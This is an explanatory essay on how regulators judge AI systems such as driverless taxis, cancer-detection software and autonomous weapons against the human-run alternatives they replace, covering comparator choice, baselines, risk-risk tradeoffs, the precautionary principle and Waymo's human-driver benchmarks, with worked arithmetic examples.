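# Judging AI risks against the harms of the human-run alternatives they replace

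## What does it mean to judge an AI system against what it replaces?

AI systems now do work that people have always done imperfectly, such as driving cars, reading medical scans and helping armies choose targets. Some of these systems will injure or kill people. One way to judge such a system is by the harm it does, and another is to compare that harm with the harm done by the people or human-run service it replaces. The comparison draws on risk regulation, economics, medicine and moral philosophy, and people who accept it in principle still disagree about what to compare with what.

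Suppose a transport regulator must decide whether to license a fleet of driverless taxis in a large city. Her engineers expect the fleet to kill six people a year, while the human drivers it would replace kill ten over the same distance. Granting the licence would mean four fewer deaths a year, but six people would die in crashes with machines she approved, and most of them would have survived if she had refused.

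The numbers are invented, and regulators never have figures this clear, but officials do face decisions of this kind. In July 2026 the US government cleared Amazon's Zoox to run a limited paid service of robotaxis without steering wheels (Claims Journal, *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls*, 2026). In November Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, took its cars off US freeways after a ban in California (Digital Journal, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*, 2026). Meanwhile, people kept driving, and NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, estimates that 16,750 people died on US roads in the first half of 2026. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* presents this as good news because the death rate per mile was the second lowest of any half-year in the country's history.

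### The terms

Harm is a bad outcome that somebody suffers, such as a death, a broken leg, a missed tumour or a wrongful refusal of benefits. Risk is the probability of future harm taken together with its severity. For a large fleet of vehicles, multiplying a tiny probability of death per mile by the many miles driven in a year gives the expected number of deaths per year.

The baseline is the state of affairs against which one measures a system's harm. The natural baseline is the counterfactual, what would have happened had nobody used the system, but nobody can observe it. A passenger who takes a driverless taxi home might otherwise have driven drunk, called a cab, caught the bus or stayed in the bar, and no crash database records which. So the regulator picks a comparator, a specific alternative to serve as the baseline. Human comparators include the average driver and, in medicine, the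 usual standard of care. For a decision about whether to deploy a system, a good comparator is a reasonable guess at what would happen without it.

An absolute standard limits harm regardless of the alternatives. A comparative standard requires a system to do no more harm than a stated comparator. A system can pass either and fail the other. Suppose the law forbids any taxi service that kills more than five people a year in this city. The fleet fails, although licensing it would save four lives. Now suppose that the human drivers killed only two people a year and the fleet killed four. The fleet would meet the legal limit, but licensing it would lead to two more deaths a year.

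An absolute limit requires no guess about what would happen without the AI system, and it keeps a bad system from being approved merely because the alternative is worse. But a regulator who applies the limit strictly will sometimes reject a system that would have been an improvement.

### The calculation

The comparison comes down to one line of arithmetic:

Change in harm = exposure × (AI harm rate − alternative's harm rate)

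Exposure is the amount of activity, such as miles driven, scans read or claims decided. A negative answer means the system reduces harm. The regulator's fleet will cover a billion miles a year, or 10 units of 100 million miles, the unit US officials usually use to state road deaths. The fleet causes 0.6 deaths per unit, compared with 1.0 for the city's average driver.

10 × (0.6 − 1.0) = −4

Licensing the fleet saves four lives a year. But a colleague might object that the fleet will mostly take passengers from the city's professional taxi drivers, who are sober, know the roads and kill only 0.4 people per unit.

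10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = +2

With this comparator, licensing the fleet adds two deaths a year, although nothing about the cars has changed. Which calculation is right depends on whose driving the fleet would displace. If half its miles come from private cars and half from professional taxis, the alternative's rate is 0.7 and the fleet saves one life a year. It breaks even when private cars account for a third of the displaced miles. A regulator trying to settle the argument would therefore learn more by asking passengers how they would otherwise travel than by running more tests on the cars.

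Real death rates vary far more than these invented ones. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) reports that in 2024 motorcyclists died at a rate of 28 per 100 million miles, against 0.78 for people in passenger cars. If a driverless vehicle's occupants died at a rate of 1, replacing 100 million miles of motorcycle travel would prevent about 27 deaths, while replacing the same distance by car would add about 0.2. The comparison also depends on the year. TRIP puts the overall US rate at 1.38 in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025, so a system with a steady rate of 1.2 would have been safer than average when road deaths peaked and more dangerous than average four years later. A developer who still quotes the 2021 figure is using a comparator that is no longer a plausible counterfactual.

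The formula also holds exposure fixed, as if the fleet would drive exactly the miles that people would have driven without it. Cheap rides may create new trips. If the fleet's miles doubled, it would kill twelve people a year where human drivers had killed ten, despite its lower rate. Something like this happened on American roads with no help from AI: between 2015 and 2025 the death rate fell by four percent, but people drove seven percent more, and deaths rose by three percent. When exposure changes, one has to multiply out each side separately and then subtract. (The new trips are also worth something to the people who take them, which a count of deaths leaves out.)

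### Demsetz and the nirvana approach

A regulator who rejects the fleet only because it will kill six people is in effect comparing it with a city where nobody dies on the road. The economist Harold Demsetz named this mistake in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), a reply to Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had argued that even perfectly competitive markets would not direct resources to invention in the best way, because spreading risk and passing on information are costly. He concluded that the best allocation would require the government, or some other body not run for profit, to pay for research.

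Demsetz granted that the market fell short of the ideal, but he denied that this showed whether the government would do better. In the passage that Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reprints, he says the "nirvana approach" presents the choice as one between "an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement". People who use this approach find a gap between the two and declare the existing arrangement inefficient. Demsetz wanted economists to compare real arrangements, all of them flawed, and choose the one that seemed likely to come closest to the ideal.

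Demsetz traced the nirvana approach to three fallacies. *Alligators in Nirvana*, a speech by Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, discusses them at some length. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is to prefer an alternative without examining it. The fallacy of the free lunch is to call an outcome wasteful by assuming that somebody could have avoided the waste at no cost. On Demsetz's reading, Arrow had made this mistake by treating shifting risk as if it were free. The "people could be different" fallacy is to design policy for people who are less timid than real people, or less careless once insured. Demsetz thought that, because government officials are people too, anyone who expected them to handle risk better had to demonstrate it.

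Ideals are still useful. Demsetz allowed an ideal as a yardstick, provided that every practical option is measured against it. In the taxi case, the yardstick can be zero road deaths. The fleet misses it by six deaths and the human drivers by ten. The regulator would be wrong to measure only one option against it.

Peirce borrows an illustration from another economist, George Stigler. The judge of an opera contest hears the first singer make some mistakes and immediately gives the prize to the second, whom he has not heard. The judge's error is skipping a singer's audition, whether that singer is the newcomer or the incumbent. Demsetz was defending an existing arrangement against a proposed one. In arguments about AI, the same reasoning usually supports the proposal, because people have just heard about the machine's mistakes. The error is easy to make, apparently even for Demsetz, who named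 it. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, argues that Demsetz took the nirvana approach in his own well-known paper on property rights by analysing a single institution while purporting to compare institutions.

### Human decisions as algorithms

The legal scholars Coglianese and Lai apply this kind of reasoning to AI in government in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), which starts from a broad definition of "algorithm". *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), a short version of their argument in The Regulatory Review, defines an algorithm as a series of steps used to reach a result, such as a cooking recipe. They say this definition also covers the workings of the human brain and the procedures that agencies, courts and legislatures use to make collective decisions. Their argument needs only the weaker claim that human decision-making is a procedure with a record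 of errors, so it does not depend on whether a brain runs an algorithm in any strict sense.

Coglianese and Lai argue that machine learning (software that finds its own patterns in data) should be judged by whether it will work better than the existing human procedure. Critics object that machine learning is complex, inscrutable, prone to bias and unaccountable. Coglianese and Lai reply that the human procedure has the same four faults, perhaps to a greater degree, so finding them in the software doesn't show which of the two is better.

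*Assessing Automated Administration*, a companion paper by Coglianese and Lai (2022), sets out the evidence. Judges' sentences vary with the race of the defendant, and decisions on disability benefits differ markedly from one official to the next. Committees don't reliably fix such problems, because groups tend to exaggerate whatever bias their members share. Coglianese and Lai also cite research suggesting that an algorithm could cut the jailing of defendants before trial by up to 42 percent with no rise in crime, and that another could help environmental inspectors find up to 600 percent more violators of water-pollution rules. These figures are projections of what would happen if officials adopted the tools, so they are weaker evidence than a record of actual use. Coglianese and Lai also list famous human failures, including the Challenger disaster and the Bay of Pigs, but say they do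 not necessarily claim AI would have prevented any of them.

Their test is whether a system improves on the status quo, task by task. The test applies only if an agency has the money and staff to run the system, a goal precise enough to state mathematically, and plenty of relevant data that match the people the system will affect well. They treat even that last condition comparatively. A forecasting model may break down in an unprecedented recession, but so may human forecasters, and the model only has to hold up better than they do.

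An agency that meets these conditions then compares the two procedures on how well they do the task, how they treat the people directly affected, and how they affect everyone else. An automated helpline may be mediocre and still be better than hours on hold. "Better than the status quo" is not quite a single test, because the results can conflict and the agency then has to decide which matters more. If automation is much cheaper but slightly less accurate, Coglianese and Lai would accept the trade for sorting letters but not for spotting safety risks on offshore oil rigs.

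### The opposite error

Comparing an AI system with the worst that people do is a mistake, as is comparing it with perfection. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) criticizes what it calls the "Awful Human Argument", which holds that machines can decide better because human decisions are often awful. The premise is frequently true, but the conclusion does not follow. The argument repeats the error of Stigler's opera judge, who gave the prize to the second singer after hearing only the first. Coglianese and Lai do not make the argument in this simple form, since they insist that an agency validate a system before relying on it.

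Solove and Matsumi raise a deeper objection, that human and machine decisions differ in kind, whereas optimists treat them as worse and better versions of the same thing. A machine works from what someone has quantified, so giving it a decision changes what the decision is about. Subtracting one harm rate from another makes sense only if both measure the same thing. They do for road deaths, and Solove and Matsumi largely set driverless cars aside. Criminal sentencing is harder. One can count how many offenders reoffend under each procedure, but there is no obvious unit for whether the sentence was merciful or whether anyone really considered the defendant's circumstances. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski finds the same weakness in risk regulation generally, which works best on harms that are easy to quantify. She adds that it tends to assume people will adopt the technology and aims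 to repair it for use, when sometimes it would be better not to use it. The formula therefore counts unmeasured harms as zero and leaves out any alternative that nobody has listed.

The missing option is often a better human service. Suppose the regulator's city could halve the deaths that its drivers cause, from ten a year to five, with lower speed limits and cameras. The fleet would save four lives a year compared with the roads as they are, but one more person would die each year than on the improved roads. A test of improvement over the status quo will miss this, because it leaves out the other practical alternatives that Demsetz said to consider. So will a safety case, the structured argument with which a developer defends a system as acceptably safe, if it mentions human drivers only as they are today. Coglianese and Lai do mention training and supervising human officials, but only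 briefly, remarking that it can be costly or ineffective or both. That may well be right for a given agency, but it is an empirical claim and needs the same validation that they demand of the software. The regulator could also use both the fleet and the cameras. Driverless taxis would presumably kill fewer people at lower speeds too, so a city with both might do better than a city with either alone.

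This comparison risks repeating the nirvana fallacy, since one can always imagine people doing better than they do. A practical alternative needs evidence that somebody could carry it out. If a neighbouring city has lowered its speed limits and counted the deaths before and after, its roads belong in the comparison. A proposal that drivers should pay more attention doesn't meet this test, because it only assumes that people could behave differently.

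## How do regulators weigh one risk against another?

Safety measures can also injure people, so regulators were comparing risks long before AI. By 1997, driver-side airbags in American cars had saved about 1,500 people and killed 19 drivers, or about 79 people saved for each one killed. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children, or about five saved for each one killed. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) uses these figures to compare regulators with doctors, whose treatments can also cause harm (called "iatrogenic" harm in medicine).

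Wiener calls the danger a measure is meant to reduce the "target risk" and a danger it increases a "countervailing risk". A choice that lowers one and raises the other is a "risk-risk tradeoff". A regulator who followed the rule "do no harm" would have banned the driver's airbag because of the 19 deaths it caused, while one who ignored side effects would have done nothing about the 32 children killed by airbags. Wiener rejects both policies and favors the largest net reduction in risk, allowing for the effort of working it out. A weaker airbag would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag could do better on both counts, which Wiener calls "risk-superior".

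### Four kinds of tradeoff

Wiener developed this approach with John Graham, a risk analyst then at Harvard. *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) classifies a tradeoff by whether the new risk is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. The table applies the four resulting categories to three AI systems, and its entries are possibilities rather than findings.

| Kind of tradeoff | Driverless taxi | Cancer-detection software | Autonomous weapon |
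|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk offset:** same type, same people | Passengers escape drunk drivers' crashes but die in crashes that software causes | The software finds tumours that doctors miss but misses others in the same group of patients | Civilians escape frightened soldiers' mistakes but die from the software's |
| **Risk substitution:** different type, same people | Passengers crash less often but walk less and become less healthy | Patients have fewer missed tumours but more needless biopsies | Civilians face fewer mistaken attacks but live under constant surveillance |
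| **Risk transfer:** same type, different people | Fewer passengers die in crashes, but more cyclists do | Doctors miss fewer tumours in well-studied groups and more in others | Fewer of the attacker's soldiers die, but more civilians do |
| **Risk transformation:** different type, different people | Passengers crash less often, but stalled taxis delay ambulances | Patients have fewer missed tumours, but false alarms lengthen the wait for heart scans | Fewer soldiers die, but the war lasts longer and more families lose their homes |

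Each system appears in every row because the category depends on which risk the regulator set out to reduce and how she groups the people affected. Fewer passenger deaths and more cyclist deaths are an offset if she treats all road users as one population, but a transfer if she counts cyclists separately. She can't count them separately if the developer publishes only the total.

In an offset, both risks involve the same harm to the same people, so the regulator can subtract one rate from the other. In a substitution, the same people face a different harm, so she must also decide, for example, how many needless biopsies are worth one tumour caught early. In a transfer, the harm is the same but falls on different people. She doesn't have to compare different harms, but subtracting the rates assumes that one person's safety can make up for another's death, which many moral philosophers dispute.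 A transformation changes both the harm and the people affected, so it raises both problems.

*Redistributing Risk* (Whipple, 1985) describes a case of risk transfer in French nuclear power. Analysts studied nine systems for controlling the waste that reactors release in normal operation. With eight of them, the workers who installed or monitored the equipment received more radiation than it spared the public, in two cases 400 times as much. Whipple sees nothing inherently wrong with this, because workers and the public differ in what they know about the risk, whether they consented to it and whether anyone pays them for it. Unlike those workers, a cyclist hit by a driverless taxi usually hasn't agreed to the risk or been paid to take it.

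Regulators often overlook countervailing risks. In *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a 1996 review of Graham and Wiener's book, Esty agrees that this happens most easily when the risk lies outside an agency's mandate or falls on people with no voice in the decision. Agencies can also overlook risks within their mandate. When NHTSA, whose job was road safety, set fuel-economy standards, critics argued that the rules would raise the price of large cars and leave more people in small or old ones, which protect them less in a crash. A federal appeals court agreed that the agency had not properly considered this risk, as Rascoff and Revesz recount in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002).

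### Child seats on planes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, did consider risks outside aviation when it decided whether to require child seats. A child under two can fly free on an adult's lap. A safety seat is safer, but using one usually means buying the child a ticket. In 2005 the FAA dropped a proposal to require the seats, reasoning that the extra fare would lead some families to drive, which is more dangerous.

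Newman, Johnston and Grossman had published the arithmetic two years earlier, in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children Traveling on Commercial Airplanes*. They estimated that a requirement would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in the air. Extra road deaths would cancel this gain if somewhere between 5 and 10 percent of the families switched to driving. Dividing the gain by the break-even share gives the number of extra road deaths if every family drove:

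0.4 ÷ 0.10 = 4

0.4 ÷ 0.05 = 8

So if 20 percent of families drove, the rule would cause between 0.8 and 1.6 road deaths a year while preventing 0.4 in the air. If only 2 percent drove, it would cause at most 0.16 and save lives overall. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and wanted the rule, doubted the FAA's claim about families switching to driving. They disagreed about how parents respond to fares, which evidence about the strength of the seats could not settle.

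The rule's cost gave the FAA another reason to refuse. Newman and his colleagues calculated that, even if nobody switched to driving, each dollar the rule added to a family's round trip would add $6.4 million to the cost of preventing one death. At $200 a ticket, preventing one death would cost about $1.3 billion. If airlines gave infants free seats, families would no longer have that reason to drive, but someone would still have to pay for the seats.

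### Road deaths after September 11

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 more deaths on US roads over the next twelve months, around six times the number of passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes. He found that every month had more fatal crashes than expected from a baseline of previous years.

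Researchers know how many people died on the roads after the 9/11 attacks, but their estimates of the extra deaths differ widely because they disagree about how many would have died without the attacks. In an earlier paper, Gigerenzer put the extra deaths in the last three months of 2001 at about 350. *Driving Fatalities after 9/11* (2009), by Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, used a statistical model to allow for other influences on road deaths and estimated 327 a month in late 2001, or nearly 1,000 over three months.

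Extra driving may not explain all of the deaths either. *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (Su et al., 2009) found a regional rise in both traffic deaths and impaired driving, which suggests that some people drove less safely after the attacks, as well as driving more. The case is still good evidence that people who avoid one risk can take on a larger one. It is weaker evidence about child seats, because a family afraid of hijackers may behave differently from a family facing a $200 fare.

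### "No action" as a forecast

The White House budget office gives US agencies guidance on choosing a baseline in Circular A-4, which covers the cost-benefit analysis of major federal rules, generally those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in November 2023. In January 2025 President Trump's order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025) directed the budget office to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one, so the 2003 text is in force again. The change matters little for baselines, since the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) found that the draft of the new version kept many of the 2003 text's ideas about them.

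Under the Circular, the baseline is the agency's best estimate of what the world would be like without the proposed rule. The agency must consider how the market will develop, what else will change, and which other regulations are on the way, so the "no action" future may look quite different from the present. In October 2026, EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* projected the effects, from 2027 to 2050, of a proposal to relax pollution rules for some oil and gas wells. Its baseline is a future in which the existing rules stay in place.

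The driverless taxis show how much such a forecast can matter. The fleet causes six deaths a year where human drivers would cause ten. If neither rate changes, licensing the fleet for ten years saves 40 lives. But if the human death rate falls by 5 percent a year as people buy cars with automatic braking, human drivers would cause about 80 deaths over the decade instead of 100, and the fleet would save only 20 lives. By the eleventh year, human drivers would be very slightly safer than the fleet. The taxis might also improve, and the regulator would have to forecast that too.

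The countervailing risk needs its own baseline. Removing asbestos from a building endangers workers, but Wiener points out that they would have faced some danger in their other jobs, so only the difference between the two belongs in the calculation.

A forecast of what would happen without a project can also mistakenly include the project. In *N. Carolina Wildlife v. N. Carolina Dep't Transp* (2012), a federal appeals court considered a toll road that planners had compared with a "no build" alternative. The data behind the 2035 projections for "no build" assumed that the road existed. The court ruled that the agencies had failed to disclose this and had misinformed the public. A transport regulator would make the same mistake if she judged driverless taxis against a forecast of road deaths that already included the reduction expected from them.

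Regulators' baselines have often been poor. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, scored the baselines in 72 US rules from 2008 to 2010 and gave them an average of 2.4 out of 5. Nineteen had either no clear baseline or one that the agency merely asserted.

Applicants also have an incentive to choose a counterfactual that makes their own project look less harmful. The environmental law group Earthjustice criticizes reviews of fossil-fuel projects in which agencies assume that somebody else will supply the fuel if they refuse a project. On this assumption, almost any project adds little pollution. An AI company can likewise argue that a rival will release an equally dangerous system anyway. That may be true, but a regulator who accepts this argument from ten companies will approve ten dangerous systems and record almost no added harm.

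### The precautionary principle

Regulators often have to decide about a new technology before anyone has the data for a good forecast. The precautionary principle is meant for this situation. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions of the principle call for precautions against any activity that might be harmful, and require the people who want to do it to prove it is safe.

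The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), accepts the weak version but argues that the strong one forbids everything. Every option carries risks, so a rule that forbids any action that might cause harm also forbids doing nothing and most precautions. In an example Whipple described in 1985, American regulators had held up new power plants for years over risks that were small compared with those of the older, dirtier plants the new ones could have replaced. Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some risks, particularly vivid ones, and overlook the rest. Someone who applies it to the driverless fleet notices the six people the taxis would kill but overlooks the ten people whom human drivers would kill.

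The best reply is that a precautionary principle can be more specific than the one Sunstein attacks. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel requires that no version of the principle be used to justify a precaution that it would also forbid. "Refuse anything that might kill someone" fails this test, because refusing the taxi fleet might kill someone too. "Prevent any single fault from disabling every taxi at once" could pass, because it would support releasing software updates in stages, which doesn't create a comparable danger unless the update is an urgent repair.

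The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the principle differently in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would have decision-makers choose the option with the least bad worst case only when they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about the gains they would give up, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. The taxi decision doesn't meet these conditions, since the regulator has good estimates and the lives saved matter a great deal. A weapon that might start a nuclear war by mistake comes much closer to meeting them. Sunstein himself supports a special principle for catastrophes, so he disagrees with Gardiner less than it first appears. His objection defeats precaution as a general rule for approving technology, but leaves room for it when a catastrophe is possible.

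### Side-benefits

Rascoff and Revesz complain that risk-tradeoff analysis counts the unexpected harms of a regulation and ignores its unexpected benefits. US limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which were meant to reduce air pollution, also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. An analyst who counts only the unexpected harms will make regulation look worse than it is.

Graham and Wiener defended the focus on harms by arguing that political incentives already lead an agency to advertise the extra benefits of its own rule. Rascoff and Revesz reply that agencies overlook both harmful and beneficial side effects, while the White House and the courts mostly push them to consider the harms. In one case, industry groups argued that reducing ground-level ozone, a pollutant, would cause more skin cancer and cataracts because ozone also shields people from ultraviolet light.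 A court made EPA study the question, and the agency concluded that these harms were negligible compared with the health benefits of cleaner air.

This criticism is hard to answer as a matter of method, because there is no good reason to count one kind of side effect and not the other. It doesn't show that side-benefits are usually as large as side-harms. Official guidance soon covered both. Under the 2003 Circular A-4, agencies should consider important side-benefits as well as countervailing risks. Graham, who had become head of the White House office that reviews regulations, introduced the Circular to the rest of the government in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*. Agencies may not follow this guidance in practice. Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, accuses US agencies of overlooking key benefits of the rules they are now repealing.

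When regulators assess AI, leaving out side-benefits biases the analysis against whichever option they treat as the intervention. If a regulator leaves them out when analysing a ban on driverless taxis, she may miss the jobs that the ban protects, and the ban will look worse than it is. If she is analysing a licence instead, she leaves out the taxis' value to blind people, and the licence looks worse than it is. She can avoid this bias by listing the good and bad effects of both options.

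### How common are tradeoffs?

Much of the case for risk-tradeoff analysis rests on examples, and some of them are doubtful. Whipple cites a study that linked child-resistant medicine caps to more accidental poisonings, perhaps because parents became careless, but this is only a correlation. Whipple also cites a study which found that car safety devices had saved drivers at the expense of pedestrians, and notes that other researchers dispute it. Wiener says he lists examples to show how widespread tradeoffs are, without vouching for each one, and that some claims are no doubt exaggerated. He is almost sure that risk regulation did more good than harm in the three decades before he wrote.

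In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said regulators had acted against a risk that was minor or didn't exist. They judged only four to be genuine false alarms, including the US swine flu vaccination programme of 1976 and the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin. They concluded that the fear of false alarms was not a reasonable argument against precaution.

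The debate continued in the *Journal of Risk Research*, where *The precautionary principle and risk--risk tradeoffs* (Graham and Wiener, 2008) commented on an article by the same three researchers, and *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective* (Hansen and Tickner, 2008) replied. The two sides' earlier work is easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. Graham and Wiener's cases show that a precaution can backfire even when the danger it addresses is real, as when airbags killed children. The count of 88 cannot refute this, because it covered false alarms, and its compilers classed risk-risk tradeoffs separately. It does show that critics of regulation often allege mistakes that don't stand up to checking, so a regulator should ask for evidence of each tradeoff.

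An AI company that says a restriction will lead to deaths is claiming there is a tradeoff of this kind. For child seats, researchers could say what share of families would have to switch to driving before the rule did more harm than good. The company should be able to say what people will use if they can't use its system, how much more dangerous that is, and how many of them would have to switch for the restriction to cause more deaths than it prevents.

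## Which human, and which alternative, should AI be compared with?

Human drivers range from drunk teenagers to bus drivers who have gone thirty years without a crash, so calling a system "safer than a human driver" means little without specifying the kind of driver. Developers, critics and lawmakers have chosen different drivers for comparison, partly because their purposes differ. A regulator forecasting whether deaths will rise or fall needs to compare the system with the drivers it would replace, but a regulator setting a standard of conduct can choose a driver better than any of them, even a hypothetical one.

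### The average driver

On its public safety page, Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver in the cities where it operates. This comparison makes sense for a forecast if the cars replace all kinds of drivers in proportion to the miles they drive. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Suppose that drunk drivers cover 2 percent of the miles in the regulator's city and cause three of its ten deaths a year. The other drivers then kill seven people over 980 million miles, or about 0.7 per 100 million miles. A fleet that killed 0.8 people per 100 million miles would beat the average of 1.0 but still be more dangerous than sober drivers.

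The average also combines different roads, weather and cars. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine comparing a new automated car on empty city streets in fair weather with an average driver in a twelve-year-old car, who also drives in snow and on dangerous secondary roads. They note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest.

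A gap of that size can reverse a result. Suppose human drivers cause 0.4 deaths per unit of driving on a safe road and 2.0 on a dangerous one, and do half their driving on each. An automated fleet has a death rate 25 percent higher than theirs on each road, but does 90 percent of its driving on the safe one.

Fleet: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.70

People, on their own mix of roads: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.20

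People, on the fleet's mix of roads: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.56

On the same mix of roads, the fleet is 25 percent more dangerous than human drivers, although it looks 42 percent safer before the analyst adjusts for that mix.

Waymo does much of this matching. Its figures for human drivers cover only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people never report to the police, but makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags. The company acknowledges that today's data don't allow a perfect comparison. In July 2026 it announced two further studies, on the time and place of driving. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) supports these studies but reports no sign that Waymo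 has matched the age of the cars, which matters because newer cars have better safety equipment.

### Better brakes, worse driver

Comparing automated taxis with human drivers in the same weather is easy to defend, because if the taxis stay in the garage when it snows, somebody else still has to make those trips. Matching for vehicle age is harder to defend, since a newer car is part of what the passenger gets. Koopman and Widen describe a case in which automated cars have 10 percent fewer deaths than the cars people drive now, but only because of automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. In that case, a person driving the same new car would do better than the computer.

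Suppose, using invented rates, that human drivers cause 1.0 deaths per unit of driving in today's mix of cars and 0.8 in new cars with automatic brakes, while a computer driver causes 0.9 in those new cars. Over 10 units, the brakes prevent two deaths, but replacing the human driver with the computer adds one back. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". They cite a 2023 analysis by Goodall in which early adopters of an automation feature crashed an estimated 11 percent more often with it on than with it off, though they were still much safer than the average US vehicle. The analysis suggests that the pattern can occur in cars that a person must supervise, but it provides little evidence about driverless taxis.

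A passenger who switches from an old car to the taxi is safer whatever the reason, so a risk subsidy does not refute a forecast that the taxis will save lives. But the developer is taking credit for safety that comes from the brakes, and the city could save twice as many lives by getting people into new cars and letting them drive. The taxis' benefit also lasts only until everyone's car has the same brakes.

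### The attentive driver

Waymo also uses a stricter comparator called NIEON, a model of a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the developing danger. Waymo (2022) introduced the underlying research on how quickly an attentive person responds and how well they avoid a collision. The company tested the model in simulations of fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. According to The Robot Report, NIEON prevented 62 percent of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent, while Waymo's software prevented 75 percent and reduced the risk by 93 percent.

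Nobody drives like NIEON all day, so it doesn't help forecast which drivers the taxis will replace. It is a strict standard for how a driver reacts, but it doesn't assess anything earlier, such as whether the driver should have been going that fast.

Waymo (2026) presents a newer model, the Reference Driver, as a careful and competent human who can also anticipate danger. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. The simulated driver predicts where another car might go, initially assuming that it will obey traffic rules. As events depart from the prediction, "surprise" accumulates. When the total passes a threshold, the simulated driver makes a new plan, weighing the risk of a collision against hard braking, lost speed and leaving the lane. In one simulation, the car ahead brakes suddenly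 and the simulated driver takes 1.4 seconds to respond: 0.6 to perceive the braking, 0.6 to abandon the old plan and 0.2 to work the pedals.

The model reproduces human failures too. In one test, an oncoming car veers into the driver's lane at an angle that leaves no obvious way out. Most people who faced this in a driving simulator crashed. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the model crashed in 82 percent of its runs, and in 52 percent when the researchers let it evaluate ten times as many plans. The model therefore describes people well but is an awkward standard for competence, since a computer could match it while crashing four times out of five. The published tests also cover only conflicts between cars (a car braking ahead, an oncoming car, and a car failing to give way), and none involves a pedestrian.

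### The careful and competent driver

Lawmakers have tended to compare automated vehicles with a careful and competent human driver. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed a looser test, which engineers now call positive risk balance. The commission thought licensing automated systems was justifiable only if it brought "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving" (quoted in Koopman and Widen). If a system passes, the commission accepts its unavoidable risks. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines the rules that came later.

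| Rule | Comparator | What the system must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| **German ethics commission (2017)** | Human driving | Less harm |
| **UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426** | A "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle" | No increase in the overall level of risk |
| **German approval rules (2022)** | The usual risk of local traffic in one clause, human-driven vehicles in another | No significant extra danger in the first clause, greater safety in the second |
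| **UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024** | "Careful and competent human drivers" | Equal or greater safety |

The fleet with 0.8 deaths per unit would satisfy the German commission if "human driving" means the average of 1.0. It would fail the UK test, because the city's ordinary sober drivers kill 0.7 per unit and careful ones presumably kill fewer. The German approval rules are the least consistent, because they combine the two comparative standards in the table with clauses that forbid an automated vehicle to endanger life and limb at all. Nolte and colleagues point out that, read literally, this absolute standard would rule out automated driving.

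None of these texts specifies how careful a careful driver must be. No crash database identifies careful drivers, so a developer cannot look up the crash rate its system should beat. The UK Act leaves the standard to a statement of safety principles that the transport secretary must prepare, and when Nolte and colleagues reviewed the Act in 2025, they knew of no detailed rules to implement it. Until such rules exist, a company can use a model like the Reference Driver as its careful and competent human, and a critic can argue for a much more cautious one.

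### The professional

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman wants automated vehicles to avoid crashes about as well as a competent commercial driver who drives defensively. He rejects the argument that the state should license any computer that drives as well as an 18-year-old because it already licenses 18-year-olds. They are a small share of drivers and soon improve, whereas a city in which every car drove like an 18-year-old might be much more dangerous than cities are now. His standard would be one of several requirements, including positive risk balance. Once a system had passed on that measure, he would not hold it back for further improvement there.

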